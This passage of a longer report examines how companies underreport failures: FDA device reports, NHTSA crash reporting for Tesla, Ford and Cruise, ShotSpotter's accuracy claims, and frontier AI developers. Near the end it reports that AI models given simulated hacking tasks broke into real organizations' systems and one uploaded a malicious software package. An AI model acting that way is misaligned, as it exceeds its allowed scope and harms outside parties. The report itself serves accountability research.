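One might expect makers to delay the most damaging news for longest, but reports of deaths were the least likely to be late:

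| Type of report | All reports | Known to be late | Share known to be late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 13% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14% |

Deaths may be easier to recognize as reportable. Makers also have less to gain by delaying, because FDA may learn of a death from the hospital, which must report it directly to the agency. But the table may make the reporting of deaths look better than it was, because makers often misclassify deaths as injuries or malfunctions, according to MedTech Dive's account of the study.

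Makers may need time to find out what happened, but the regulation lets them submit an incomplete report within 30 days, explain what is missing, and add the rest later (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*). The need to investigate therefore doesn't explain a delay of six months. A maker that waits for a complete investigation before reporting has misunderstood the rule or ignored it.

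Three makers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports. All 3,028 makers in the study had an interest in their own products' success, so that interest alone can't explain why the delays were so concentrated. Some makers may keep worse records or face less pressure to report on time. Others may have more late reports only because they sell millions of devices. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing what share of each maker's reports were late.

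BD, whose infusion pumps were among the devices with the most late reports, gave MedTech Dive a different explanation. After an FDA inspection in March 2020, the company reviewed 2 million service records dating from 2018 and reported the events it found. BD said these were not delayed reports of customer complaints. But the 30-day reporting period can start when any employee learns of a reportable event, so BD may have missed the deadline if its staff had recorded a reportable fault in 2018.

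Service records are an example of what McGregor calls "incident analogues", records that describe failures but are not labeled as failures. If BD had never searched these records, it would not have filed its late reports, and it would look better in the study.

In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines because the foam that muffled their noise was breaking down. An investigation by ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found that the company had accumulated thousands of adverse event reports before notifying the FDA.

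Everhart and colleagues could not determine why makers report late. They think timely reporting is feasible because makers submitted most reports on time. They suggest that FDA send warning letters, publish the names of makers or devices with many late reports, and require a date on every report. An editorial published with the study goes further and proposes monitoring devices through routine health records, which don't depend on the maker's decision to report.

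### Harm missing from company-funded trials

The BD and Philips cases show that makers can hold information about failures without reporting it, but they don't show what someone with no stake would have reported from the same evidence. A dispute over Medtronic's Infuse comes closer to showing that. Infuse contains rhBMP-2, a manufactured version of a protein that makes bone grow. Surgeons use it to join bones in the spine instead of transplanting bone from the patient's hip.

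Carragee, Hurwitz and Weiner (2011), in *A critical review of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 trials*, examined 13 industry-sponsored publications covering 780 patients who received rhBMP-2. None of the publications attributed an adverse event to the product. Carragee and colleagues compared them with FDA summaries of trial data, later studies and other databases, and estimated that between 10% and 50% of patients had adverse events associated with rhBMP-2, depending on the operation. Even at 10%, about 78 of the 780 patients would have had adverse events, so chance does not explain why the publications reported none.

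FDA documents contained some adverse events that the journal articles left out. In other cases, the articles may have mentioned a complication without linking it to rhBMP-2. Surgeons who read only the articles would have thought the product had no known side effects. But surgery on the front of the neck carried an estimated 40% greater risk of early complications with rhBMP-2, and some of these complications were life-threatening.

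Carragee and colleagues had hindsight and could draw on studies published after the original articles. Two other teams later reanalyzed Medtronic's own trials. In August 2011 the company agreed to share its data through Yale University, which chose one team at the University of York and another at Oregon Health & Science University. *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) reports that both teams received data from 17 trials with 2,091 patients, half of whom had been given rhBMP-2. The teams could not see each other's methods or findings, and any questions for Medtronic went through Yale.

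The Oregon team concluded that early journal articles had misrepresented both the benefits and the harms, partly by reporting results selectively (Fu, Selph and colleagues, *Effectiveness and harms of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 in spine fusion*). The York team also found that the articles reported adverse events poorly, and called the data "sparse and inconsistent" (University of York, 2013). But it found that adding the unpublished data did not substantially change the results on effectiveness.

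Low and colleagues found that the two teams reached similar estimates for most harms but disagreed on some points, such as whether rhBMP-2 helped the bones join. This disagreement gives a rough idea of how far two groups can differ when neither works for the maker. It is much smaller than the difference between finding no harm from a product and finding that it may have important harms.

The reanalysis also suggests that Carragee and colleagues' estimate includes many complications that patients would have had anyway. In lower back surgery, Fu and colleagues found a similar overall risk of adverse events with rhBMP-2 and with transplanted bone. By two years, 77% to 93% of patients had had at least one. Some harms were more common with rhBMP-2, including wound complications and difficulty swallowing after neck surgery. The Oregon team found 3.45 times the risk of cancer with rhBMP-2 at two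 years, but the cases were few and of different kinds. Neither team found a statistically significant increase at four years.

None of the 13 publications attributed any harm to the product. Nearly every patient had some complication, so a surgeon could honestly blame the operation for a patient's leg pain. Hospitals gave a similar reason for failing to record harm, saying they couldn't distinguish it from the patient's illness. But a trial has a comparison group to help identify the cause, and honest uncertainty should also have led some authors to blame the product too readily.

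Evidence also suggests that Medtronic influenced what the articles said. Senate Finance Committee investigators found an email in which a Medtronic employee advised against publishing some adverse events in a 2005 journal article, according to Healio (2012). The company also paid $210 million in royalties and consulting fees between 1996 and 2010 to doctors who wrote about Infuse. It did not disclose its role in shaping 13 studies of the product, which came to bring in $800 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Senate* (2012). Medtronic denied improperly influencing the articles or intending to underreport adverse events, and called the committee's description of the payments "misleading and unfair", according to Star Tribune's *Medtronic's pull influenced Infuse articles, report finds*.

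Aspenberg (2011), in *Under-reported complications related to BMP use in spine surgery*, considers several of the articles deliberately deceitful. He adds that inventors and paid investigators may also delude themselves about a new method. He contrasts these articles with research on the same protein in shinbone fractures, where researchers seem to have reported unfavorable results carefully. Commercial interest in a product therefore does not always lead researchers to hide its problems.

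The gap between the harm that occurred and the harm the articles reported may be larger than the reanalysis suggests. Fu and colleagues found that the trials had recorded harm poorly and that none was truly independent of industry. The York and Oregon teams could not find complications that trial staff never wrote down.

The articles were also not adverse event reports, so the dispute does not show that Medtronic broke the 30-day rule. The data it gave Yale included 1,229 reports submitted to the FDA between July 2003 and July 2012. But a company that meets its legal duty to a regulator can still leave doctors with a misleading picture of its product.

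### Few reports about AI-enabled devices

Reports about software have historically been a tiny part of MAUDE. From 2015 to 2019, the database received 5.1 million reports, and 215 of them concerned medical devices that consist only of software, according to *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*. Many AI products are software-only devices, while others are part of a machine such as a scanner or a heart monitor.

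In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 devices that use AI to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. They state that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure seems too high, because the four most-reported types of product in their own breakdown accounted for 776 reports, or 82%. But the reports were clearly concentrated, with 319 about a laboratory system that identifies microbes and 275 about a blood glucose meter sold by DarioHealth.

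Many reports also lacked basic information:

| Missing information | AI-enabled devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| When it happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Makers may not be to blame for all of these gaps. DarioHealth sells its meter directly to patients, and some of its reports describe users who refused to help investigate or never answered its messages. Most of the reports involve two products, so the table may reflect those products more than AI in general. But missing information matters more for AI, because a system that works well at one hospital may work badly at another with different patients, and researchers can't detect this if nobody records the location.

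Babic and colleagues suggest that the products with the most reports may have particularly diligent makers, so the number of reports about DarioHealth's meter doesn't necessarily mean it is unusually dangerous. The reports provide some support for this. In one, a DarioHealth customer had used expired test strips. A maker doesn't have to report an error that was solely the user's fault unless someone was seriously hurt, so the company may have reported more than the law required. It also reported two deaths that relatives had either described as unrelated to the device or not connected with it.

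Conversely, a product with few reports is not necessarily safe. The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely, had only two reports, both describing a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody can say whether two was a low number without knowing how often hospitals used the platform.

Another company, HeartFlow, reported an injury after its heart analysis gave a patient a false negative result. It submitted the report even though it traced the error to an analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues regard this as overreporting, but the FDA's rules cover serious injuries to which user error contributed, so HeartFlow probably had to report it.

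Some AI failures don't fit the reporting system. Suppose a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out not to have it. The program may still be working correctly, because about one in five such patients should not have the disease. But if it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong with it. A hospital can discover this only by comparing many predictions with outcomes, while an adverse event report usually describes one patient. A maker that isn't trying to hide anything could therefore fail to report a serious fault because it never sees the pattern.

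The maker also depends on what users tell it. Babic and colleagues describe doctors who find an AI tool useless and ignore it. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024) lists obstacles much like those that keep hospital staff from reporting other harm. For example, users may not realize that a device contributed to the harm.

Babic and colleagues propose that makers send FDA an update every three months if they change an AI system's training data significantly or if the system is used under substantially different conditions. These updates would help reveal failures that a single report can't. But makers would still decide which changes were significant, as they now decide which malfunctions are likely to cause serious harm.

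### Recalled devices with no matching reports

A recall is a partial check on these decisions because it shows that somebody found a problem serious enough to act on. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI-enabled devices that FDA had authorized by August 31, 2024. They searched for each device in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries, which makers issue when they correct a problem with a device.

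| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (3%) |

Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching entry in either source, so makers may have recalled about half of the devices without first reporting a problem. That would be surprising, because under FDA's guidance a malfunction that leads to certain recalls or corrections is itself reportable.

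However, the researchers matched entries by the names of the maker and the device. Their search would miss a hospital's report of a scanner fault if the report didn't name the AI program running on the scanner, or if it used an old name after another company had bought the product. European notices are also of little help for products sold only in the United States.

The search included only reports published by August 31, 2024. If a maker recalled a device that spring and reported the malfunction six months late, the study would count the device as having no report. The study could also miss some underreporting, because the table does not show whether reports came before the recall. Some of the 21 recalled devices with entries may have had none until the recall drew attention to them.

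A maker can also find a fault in its own tests and recall the device before the fault affects a patient. In that case there may be no earlier event to report, and the missing entry reflects good monitoring. To tell these possibilities apart, someone would have to read the 22 recall notices, find out when each maker first learned of the problem, and search MAUDE by hand under every name the product had used.

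The number of recalled devices depends on how researchers count. A team from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News. Makers usually start recalls themselves, so recalls are not an independent check on them. A company that overlooks or hides a fault may neither report it nor recall the device.

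The study by Ren and colleagues suggests that regulators should be wary when a maker blames its users. Of the 31 devices with reported problems in how people used them, 12 (39%) had been recalled, compared with 3.6% of the other devices. Devices with any reported problem were recalled more often, so this comparison exaggerates the importance of usage problems. Still, it fits the FDA's warning that user errors can point to a design fault.

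### Disagreement over what the reports mean

Reuters found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Of these, at least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others may have concerned a broken cable, a flat battery, or an AI error that nobody recognized.

Makers often interpret such reports differently from the people who complained. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to "user confusion" or to the way the data were displayed, but declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case. Medtronic has the technical data and may be right, but outsiders can't check its conclusion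 without those data. Even if the AI worked correctly, a confusing display may lead a doctor to overlook an abnormal rhythm and give the patient the wrong treatment.

The most serious dispute concerns the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added AI to the software. TruDi had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. By late 2025 the FDA had received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured. Most of the reports alleged that TruDi had shown surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

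Two patients who had strokes after damage to a major artery have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One of them claims that Acclarent's president wanted to add AI "as a marketing tool", and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Acclarent denies them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there is "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI caused any of the alleged injuries. It said the reports show only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong.

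Integra is right that the reports alone can't establish the cause. The FDA gives the same warning and adds that it sometimes receives several reports about one incident. But these limits do not show that the AI was harmless. An injury report is supposed to prompt the maker to investigate whether the device contributed.

The rise in reports is also weak evidence that TruDi became more dangerous. Reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than 3 a year to about 25. That could happen with no change in safety if surgeons used TruDi three times as often and reported three times as large a share of its failures. Sales may well have grown after Acclarent advertised the AI, and publicity about the injuries could have encouraged other surgeons to report errors. Lawsuits can also add reports, because the FDA expects makers to treat legal documents as a possible source of complaints.

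People with a financial stake in a product may also be present when it fails. The same surgeon performed both operations and had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent through 2024, including at least $135,000 for work related to TruDi. There is no evidence that these payments affected what anyone reported. One of the lawsuits claims that the surgeon had warned Acclarent about unresolved problems before it added the AI, but Reuters could not establish this.

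That lawsuit also claims that an Acclarent representative was in the operating room and was hit by the patient's blood. If so, the company almost certainly knew about the event. Acclarent says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it, which could affect who had to report the injury. European law makes a named person responsible for a device maker's safety reports, but that person would still need to know which company counts as the maker.

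The FDA now has fewer specialists to help it judge such disputes. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its main research units were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025, according to former employees. An investigator with access to TruDi's records could compare the positions the system displayed with the patients' scans and check whether the errors began with the AI update. The number of operations each year would show how much of the increase in reports came from wider use.

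## What AI companies report about failures of their own systems

Crashes that a company should have reported and didn't are easier to find than unreported failures of surgical software. A crash leaves a wreck, and often a police file, an injured stranger and a recording inside the car, while a surgeon may never learn that software showed an instrument in the wrong place. Companies also have a clear interest in reporting few crashes, because some advertise their driving software as safer than a human driver.

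### The US crash-reporting order

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving driving software. Driver-assistance software, such as Ford's BlueCruise or Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. Automated driving software, such as a robotaxi's, is meant to do all the driving.

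NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a serious crash if the driving software was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A crash is serious if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving software, a crash is also serious if a vehicle needs towing. Robotaxi companies must report many lesser crashes once a month, including those likely to have caused more than $1,000 in damage.

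A customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story starts the five-day reporting period, even if the company doubts the claim or hasn't checked the facts. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. Medical device makers have more freedom, since they can file nothing if they decide their product was not to blame.

The version of NHTSA's crash-reporting order that took effect in June 2025 is looser than the one before. It ended a one-day deadline for reporting some crashes, according to Mondaq. Companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing, according to the Department of Transportation. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a robotaxi company also no longer has to report a crash in which another car bumps its robotaxi and does less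 than $1,000 of damage.

NHTSA describes the changes as removing unnecessary burdens. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version did little about underreporting. The changes also make trends harder to interpret. If driver-assistance reports fell after June 2025, the software might have improved, or companies might have stopped reporting crashes in which a car needed a tow.

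NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive, so the reports alone can't provide a crash rate. The order also doesn't cover near misses. Drivers can report some of what the order leaves out. By December 2025, NHTSA had 80 reports of traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving, of which 62 came from drivers, 14 from Tesla and 4 from the media, according to Electrek (2026).

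### Crashes that carmakers don't know about

The five days start when the company learns of a crash, which may be long after it happens. Two fatal crashes in early 2024 show how this can happen. In San Antonio, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary car at about 75 miles per hour and killed that car's driver. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary car and two people died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't fine anyone, examined both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

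Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators asked about it. Ford told NHTSA after learning of each crash, so it may have met both deadlines.

Ford's systems had already collected signs of the Philadelphia crash. The car had called 911 automatically and sent crash data to Ford, but those data did not show whether BlueCruise was on. A separate program, which records whether drivers are watching the road, showed BlueCruise in hands-free mode 23 seconds before the impact, within the order's 30-second window. Once Ford had both records, it could have identified the crash by matching them, but it had not designed either program to find reportable crashes.

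The number of driver-assistance crashes reported from July 2021 to December 2025 varied enormously between carmakers:

| Carmaker | Crashes reported |
|---|---|
| Tesla | 2,439 |
| Next highest | 99 |
| Third highest | 60 |
| Eight others | 10 to 31 each |
| Nine others | Fewer than 10 each |

The NTSB suspects that much of this difference comes from the data that cars send to their makers. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from this data. Ford's data programs don't transmit whether an airbag inflated, and they supplied at most two of its 35 reports. More than half of the new cars that other large carmakers sold for the 2023 model year had software that could steer and control speed at the same time, so the NTSB concluded that companies probably underreport crashes involving this software.

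Data from cars can't explain the whole difference, however. Without such data, Tesla would still have reported at least 415 crashes that it learned of from complaints, the media and other sources. That is about as many as all the other carmakers reported together. Tesla's drivers may use the software more, or its cars may crash more often while using it. Press attention to Tesla may also bring more of its crashes to light.

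A carmaker that wanted to report few crashes could therefore avoid building a system to detect them. There is no evidence that Ford did this deliberately, and its staff may never have considered using the data for crash reports. But if Ford had been losing sales because the data were missing, it would have had a stronger reason to look for the data.

Consumer Reports (2026) wants NHTSA to make companies look for crashes if they have the technology. NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require new cars with driver-assistance software to automatically notify the maker of reportable crashes. NTSB had previously asked for a rule requiring companies to report both crashes and the miles driven with such software. It closed that request in 2026 with the label "Unacceptable Action".

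### Tesla's late reports

Tesla has the best crash data of any large carmaker, but it has reported some crashes very late. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) describes an audit of Tesla that the agency opened in August 2025, after finding many reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. The rules at the time required Tesla to report most of these crashes within one or five days of learning about them. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

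In September 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of 123 crash reports that were possibly late (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). These make up about 5% of the driver-assistance crashes Tesla had reported by the end of 2025. For some, Tesla had listed the source as "Internal Data Process Review", which suggests that it found the crashes by going back through data it already held. BD's late reports about infusion pumps came from a similar review of old service records.

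Tesla's explanation is plausible. It submitted many of the reports in a single batch, as it would have if it had fixed a fault and then cleared the backlog. It submitted others on a rolling basis, which a single fault explains less well. A fault should have delayed reports of minor and serious crashes alike, whereas a company trying to protect its reputation would have delayed reports of the most damaging ones. NHTSA published the report numbers, so researchers could test this by comparing the severity of the 123 crashes with that of the crashes Tesla reported on time.

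Even if the cause was an unintentional fault, Tesla's interest in FSD's success could have affected how long the fault lasted. Engineers would soon notice a fault that cut off the data they use to improve FSD, but losing only the crash reports would not hurt anyone whose job was to improve or sell FSD. NHTSA therefore asked how Tesla finds out about such faults and how quickly its staff must repair them.

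In September NHTSA also asked Tesla to list every reportable crash since August 2021 that it knew about from customers but had not reported. The list would have been a direct check for missing reports, though one that Tesla conducted itself. NHTSA dropped that request from a revised letter in October and instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its own data don't confirm, and why it had not reported one crash that killed four people. Tesla blamed that crash on a drunk driver, according to the headline of the news story that NHTSA cited, but the order requires Tesla to report any fatal crash with the software on, whoever was at fault.

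NHTSA's audit of Tesla's late crash reports was still open in January 2026, when Tesla asked for more time to answer a different NHTSA investigation. Tesla said that responding to several investigations at once, including the audit, was "unduly burdensome". NHTSA has not announced a result or a penalty from the audit.

Another NHTSA investigation suggests that some crashes are missing altogether. It examined how well FSD copes with glare, fog and dust, and one of the crashes it covered is also on the list of 123. Tesla said that limits in how it stored and labeled data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA concluded in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that these limits could have led to underreporting for part of the period.

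The same investigation included a fatal crash in November 2023 that Tesla reported seven months later, on June 27, 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the part of FSD that detects poor visibility. Tesla may have learned about the crash only shortly before reporting it, in which case the report was on time. But if the delay in reporting also delayed the update, other drivers went without it for longer than necessary.

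### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla publishes its own comparisons of FSD with human drivers. Its chief financial officer has called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has displayed a chart with the figure "85% less crashes". US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal challenged these figures in a letter that drew on a Reuters investigation (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

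One objection to Tesla's crash statistics is that the company counted its own crashes only if an airbag inflated, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Suppose two groups of cars each have 100 crashes that require a tow, and airbags inflate in 50 of the crashes in each group. Counting only the airbag crashes in the first group and all the tow crashes in the second would make the first look twice as safe. National figures for airbag crashes were available, so Tesla could have used the same measure for both.

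Tesla also compared its cars with all cars on American roads, which are older on average and have fewer safety features. It counted a crash against FSD only if FSD was on at some point in the five seconds before impact. If a car using FSD drifts toward a barrier and the driver takes control eight seconds before hitting it, Tesla must report the crash to NHTSA but leaves it out of FSD's crash rate. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher, writes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla explains the five seconds as the time a driver needs to recognize a hazard and take control. He criticizes the comparison but approves of Tesla's decision to count crashes regardless of who was to blame.

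Tesla has since published a page of safety evidence, *Article 39*, that avoids one of these problems by comparing FSD with Teslas that people drove themselves and that had similar safety features. *Article 39* gives a 99% lower rate of minor collisions for FSD during highway lane changes. But drivers choose when to use FSD and may avoid it in difficult traffic. They also supervise it, so the figure measures how safe FSD is with a person watching it. If a driver stops FSD from hitting a truck, no crash is counted.

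Tesla has records of near misses. Reuters interviewed former employees who had labeled video from Tesla's cars, and some described cars using FSD that had almost hit children. Seven of the former employees would not trust FSD to drive them, according to Carrier Management's (2026) version of the investigation. Their job was to find failures, so their impression of FSD may be worse than the average trip would justify. Only Tesla could say how often such near misses happen, because the order does not require it to report them.

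Critics' comparisons can also mislead. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, which Fortune (2026) describes as about eight times the human rate, based on human drivers crashing once per 500,000 miles. But Tesla must report even minor robotaxi crashes, whereas people often settle a scratched bumper privately, so part of the difference may come from a larger share of robotaxi crashes being reported. Details of the 14 crashes would help show how many were minor, but NHTSA lets companies ask it to keep their crash descriptions confidential. According to the senators, Tesla is the only company that routinely asks for this.

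### What Cruise left out

A company can also report a crash on time and omit the most important part. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

After one of its robotaxis hit a pedestrian and dragged her, Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA but left out the dragging. The omission mattered because another driver had caused the collision, while the robotaxi's software caused the dragging. A reader of Cruise's report would have thought the robotaxi had simply been unable to stop in time.

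The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated on behalf of Cruise and General Motors, found in January 2024 that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after it happened. Staff had planned to inform officials by showing them the full video, but a poor internet connection disrupted some of the showings and nobody described the dragging aloud. The firm found no deliberate plan to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an adversarial attitude toward regulators, and a preoccupation with correcting false news reports that Cruise had caused the initial collision.

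Cruise later accepted a harsher account in a November 2024 agreement with the US Department of Justice, admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreeing to pay $500,000. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. These sums were tiny for a company that had cost General Motors billions of dollars, but Cruise's other losses were much larger. California suspended its permit to run driverless cars three weeks after the crash, its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a year later.

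Cruise would have suffered some of those losses even if it had reported the dragging, since its software had badly injured someone. But the dragging was almost certain to come out, because there was a video and the woman had survived, so staying silent makes little sense as a calculation. The silence is easier to understand if Cruise's staff were so intent on showing that the other driver had caused the collision that they gave too little thought to what their own car did next.

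### Accuracy figures that count silence as success

Cruise's staff knew about the failure they left out, but a company can also publish a flattering figure because its customers don't tell it about failures. ShotSpotter, sold by SoundThinking, uses microphones to listen for gunfire in cities. Software picks out bangs that might be gunshots, a SoundThinking employee reviews the recording, and the system alerts the police.

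SoundThinking has advertised 97% accuracy across all its customers from 2019 to 2021. It paid a consulting firm, Edgeworth Analytics, to check the figure. However, the calculation relied on police departments to report mistakes, such as a shooting that the microphones missed or an alert set off by a firework. If officers found nothing and reported no error, the alert counted as correct.

New York City's comptroller, who audits city agencies, published figures in 2024 that show how much this matters. In June 2023, New York police responded to 940 ShotSpotter alerts:

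| What the police concluded | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| There had been a shooting | 122 | 13% |
| There had been no shooting | 47 | 5% |
| They could not tell | 771 | 82% |

ShotSpotter was right 95% of the time if every alert counts as correct unless the police found otherwise, and 13% of the time if only confirmed shootings count. Among the 169 alerts on which the police reached a conclusion, it was right 72% of the time. But those alerts may not be typical, since it is easier to confirm a shooting with a victim than to establish that a sound was a firework.

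SoundThinking objects to treating unconfirmed alerts as false. Someone can fire a gun, hit nobody, pick up the cartridge cases and leave before the police arrive, and a revolver doesn't eject its cases. This is a good argument against the 13% figure, but it is an equally good one against the 97% figure. If an officer who finds nothing can't tell whether a gun was fired, the lack of an error report isn't evidence that one was.

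Police officers also have little reason to report ShotSpotter's mistakes, because reporting takes time and they may never hear the result. Their chiefs may have defended the contract to the city council, which gives the department a stake in the system. SoundThinking can therefore benefit from underreporting even if it hides nothing.

Someone outside SoundThinking could test its system better, without depending on the police, by firing guns at times and places unknown to the company's reviewers and counting how many shots the system detected. To estimate false alerts, independent listeners could review a random sample of recordings alongside known gunshots and fireworks, without knowing what the company's staff had decided.

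### AI models that broke into outside systems

*Frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, often know about failures that outsiders would struggle to discover. Many of these failures occur during the companies' own tests, which customers and police don't see.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems belonging to other organizations. Anthropic had asked the models to break into simulated systems to measure their hacking ability. The models had been told that everything was simulated, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public collection of software. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings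 were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to conceal what they did.

British government testers reported a separate incident involving a Claude model. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

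A developer deserves more credit for disclosing an incident that nobody else had noticed. If a hacked company has already traced the attack to the developer, admitting the incident probably does the developer less harm than staying silent. Anthropic disclosed its four incidents itself, which is stronger evidence of openness than confirming a story that others are about to publish. Even a voluntary disclosure doesn't show how many other incidents a developer found and kept to itself.

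Anthropic acknowledged that the internet setup in these incidents was faulty, but it still judged the models' behavior to be misaligned, meaning that the models had acted against their developer's intentions. A company trying to protect its product's reputation could have blamed the setup instead, much as a hospital might blame a doctor for not proofreading a scribe's note.

Anthropic's account of its own progress has been less reliable. In November, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models had understated how much the company's research was speeding up. The understatement concerned the pace of research, so it was not a failure to report a harm or near miss. It is relevant because an outside reviewer who had seen internal data gave a less reassuring account than the company had.

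One possible reason for this difference is Anthropic's stake in the answer. Another is that the pace was changing quickly, and some of the evidence may have become clear only after August. In a separate assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

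Anthropic made that assessment possible by giving METR access to internal data, but it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. This may be a sound reason, but it leaves readers unable to judge the redacted evidence. Such reviews also depend on employees being able to speak freely to evaluators, which is part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

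### What the law requires developers to report

Several laws now require frontier developers to report their most serious failures:

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen models or loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in an emergency |
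| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | "Critical safety incidents", largely following California's approach | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| The EU's AI Act | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

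The EU's voluntary code of practice sets more precise reporting deadlines, from two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have a yearly independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

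The developer usually decides first whether an event must be reported. NHTSA's order leaves carmakers less discretion, because an allegation is enough to require a report and an inflated airbag is easy to recognize. California's law requires a much harder judgment, which is whether a model's deception has "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe. Employees who want to sell the model could honestly disagree about that with those who want to restrict it.

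Anthropic probably did not have to report its four incidents under California's law. The law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. There is no indication that the incidents killed or injured anyone, and the damage was far below that amount. The law's clause on deception excludes behavior that a test was designed to elicit, and Anthropic found no deception anyway. The law therefore does not always require a developer to report that its model broke into a stranger's computers.

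European law might cover such break-ins, because the code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers the hacking incidents, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The exemption excludes tests in real-world conditions, so it may not apply if a test that reached the real world by mistake counts as one. Reuters reported on December 4, 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

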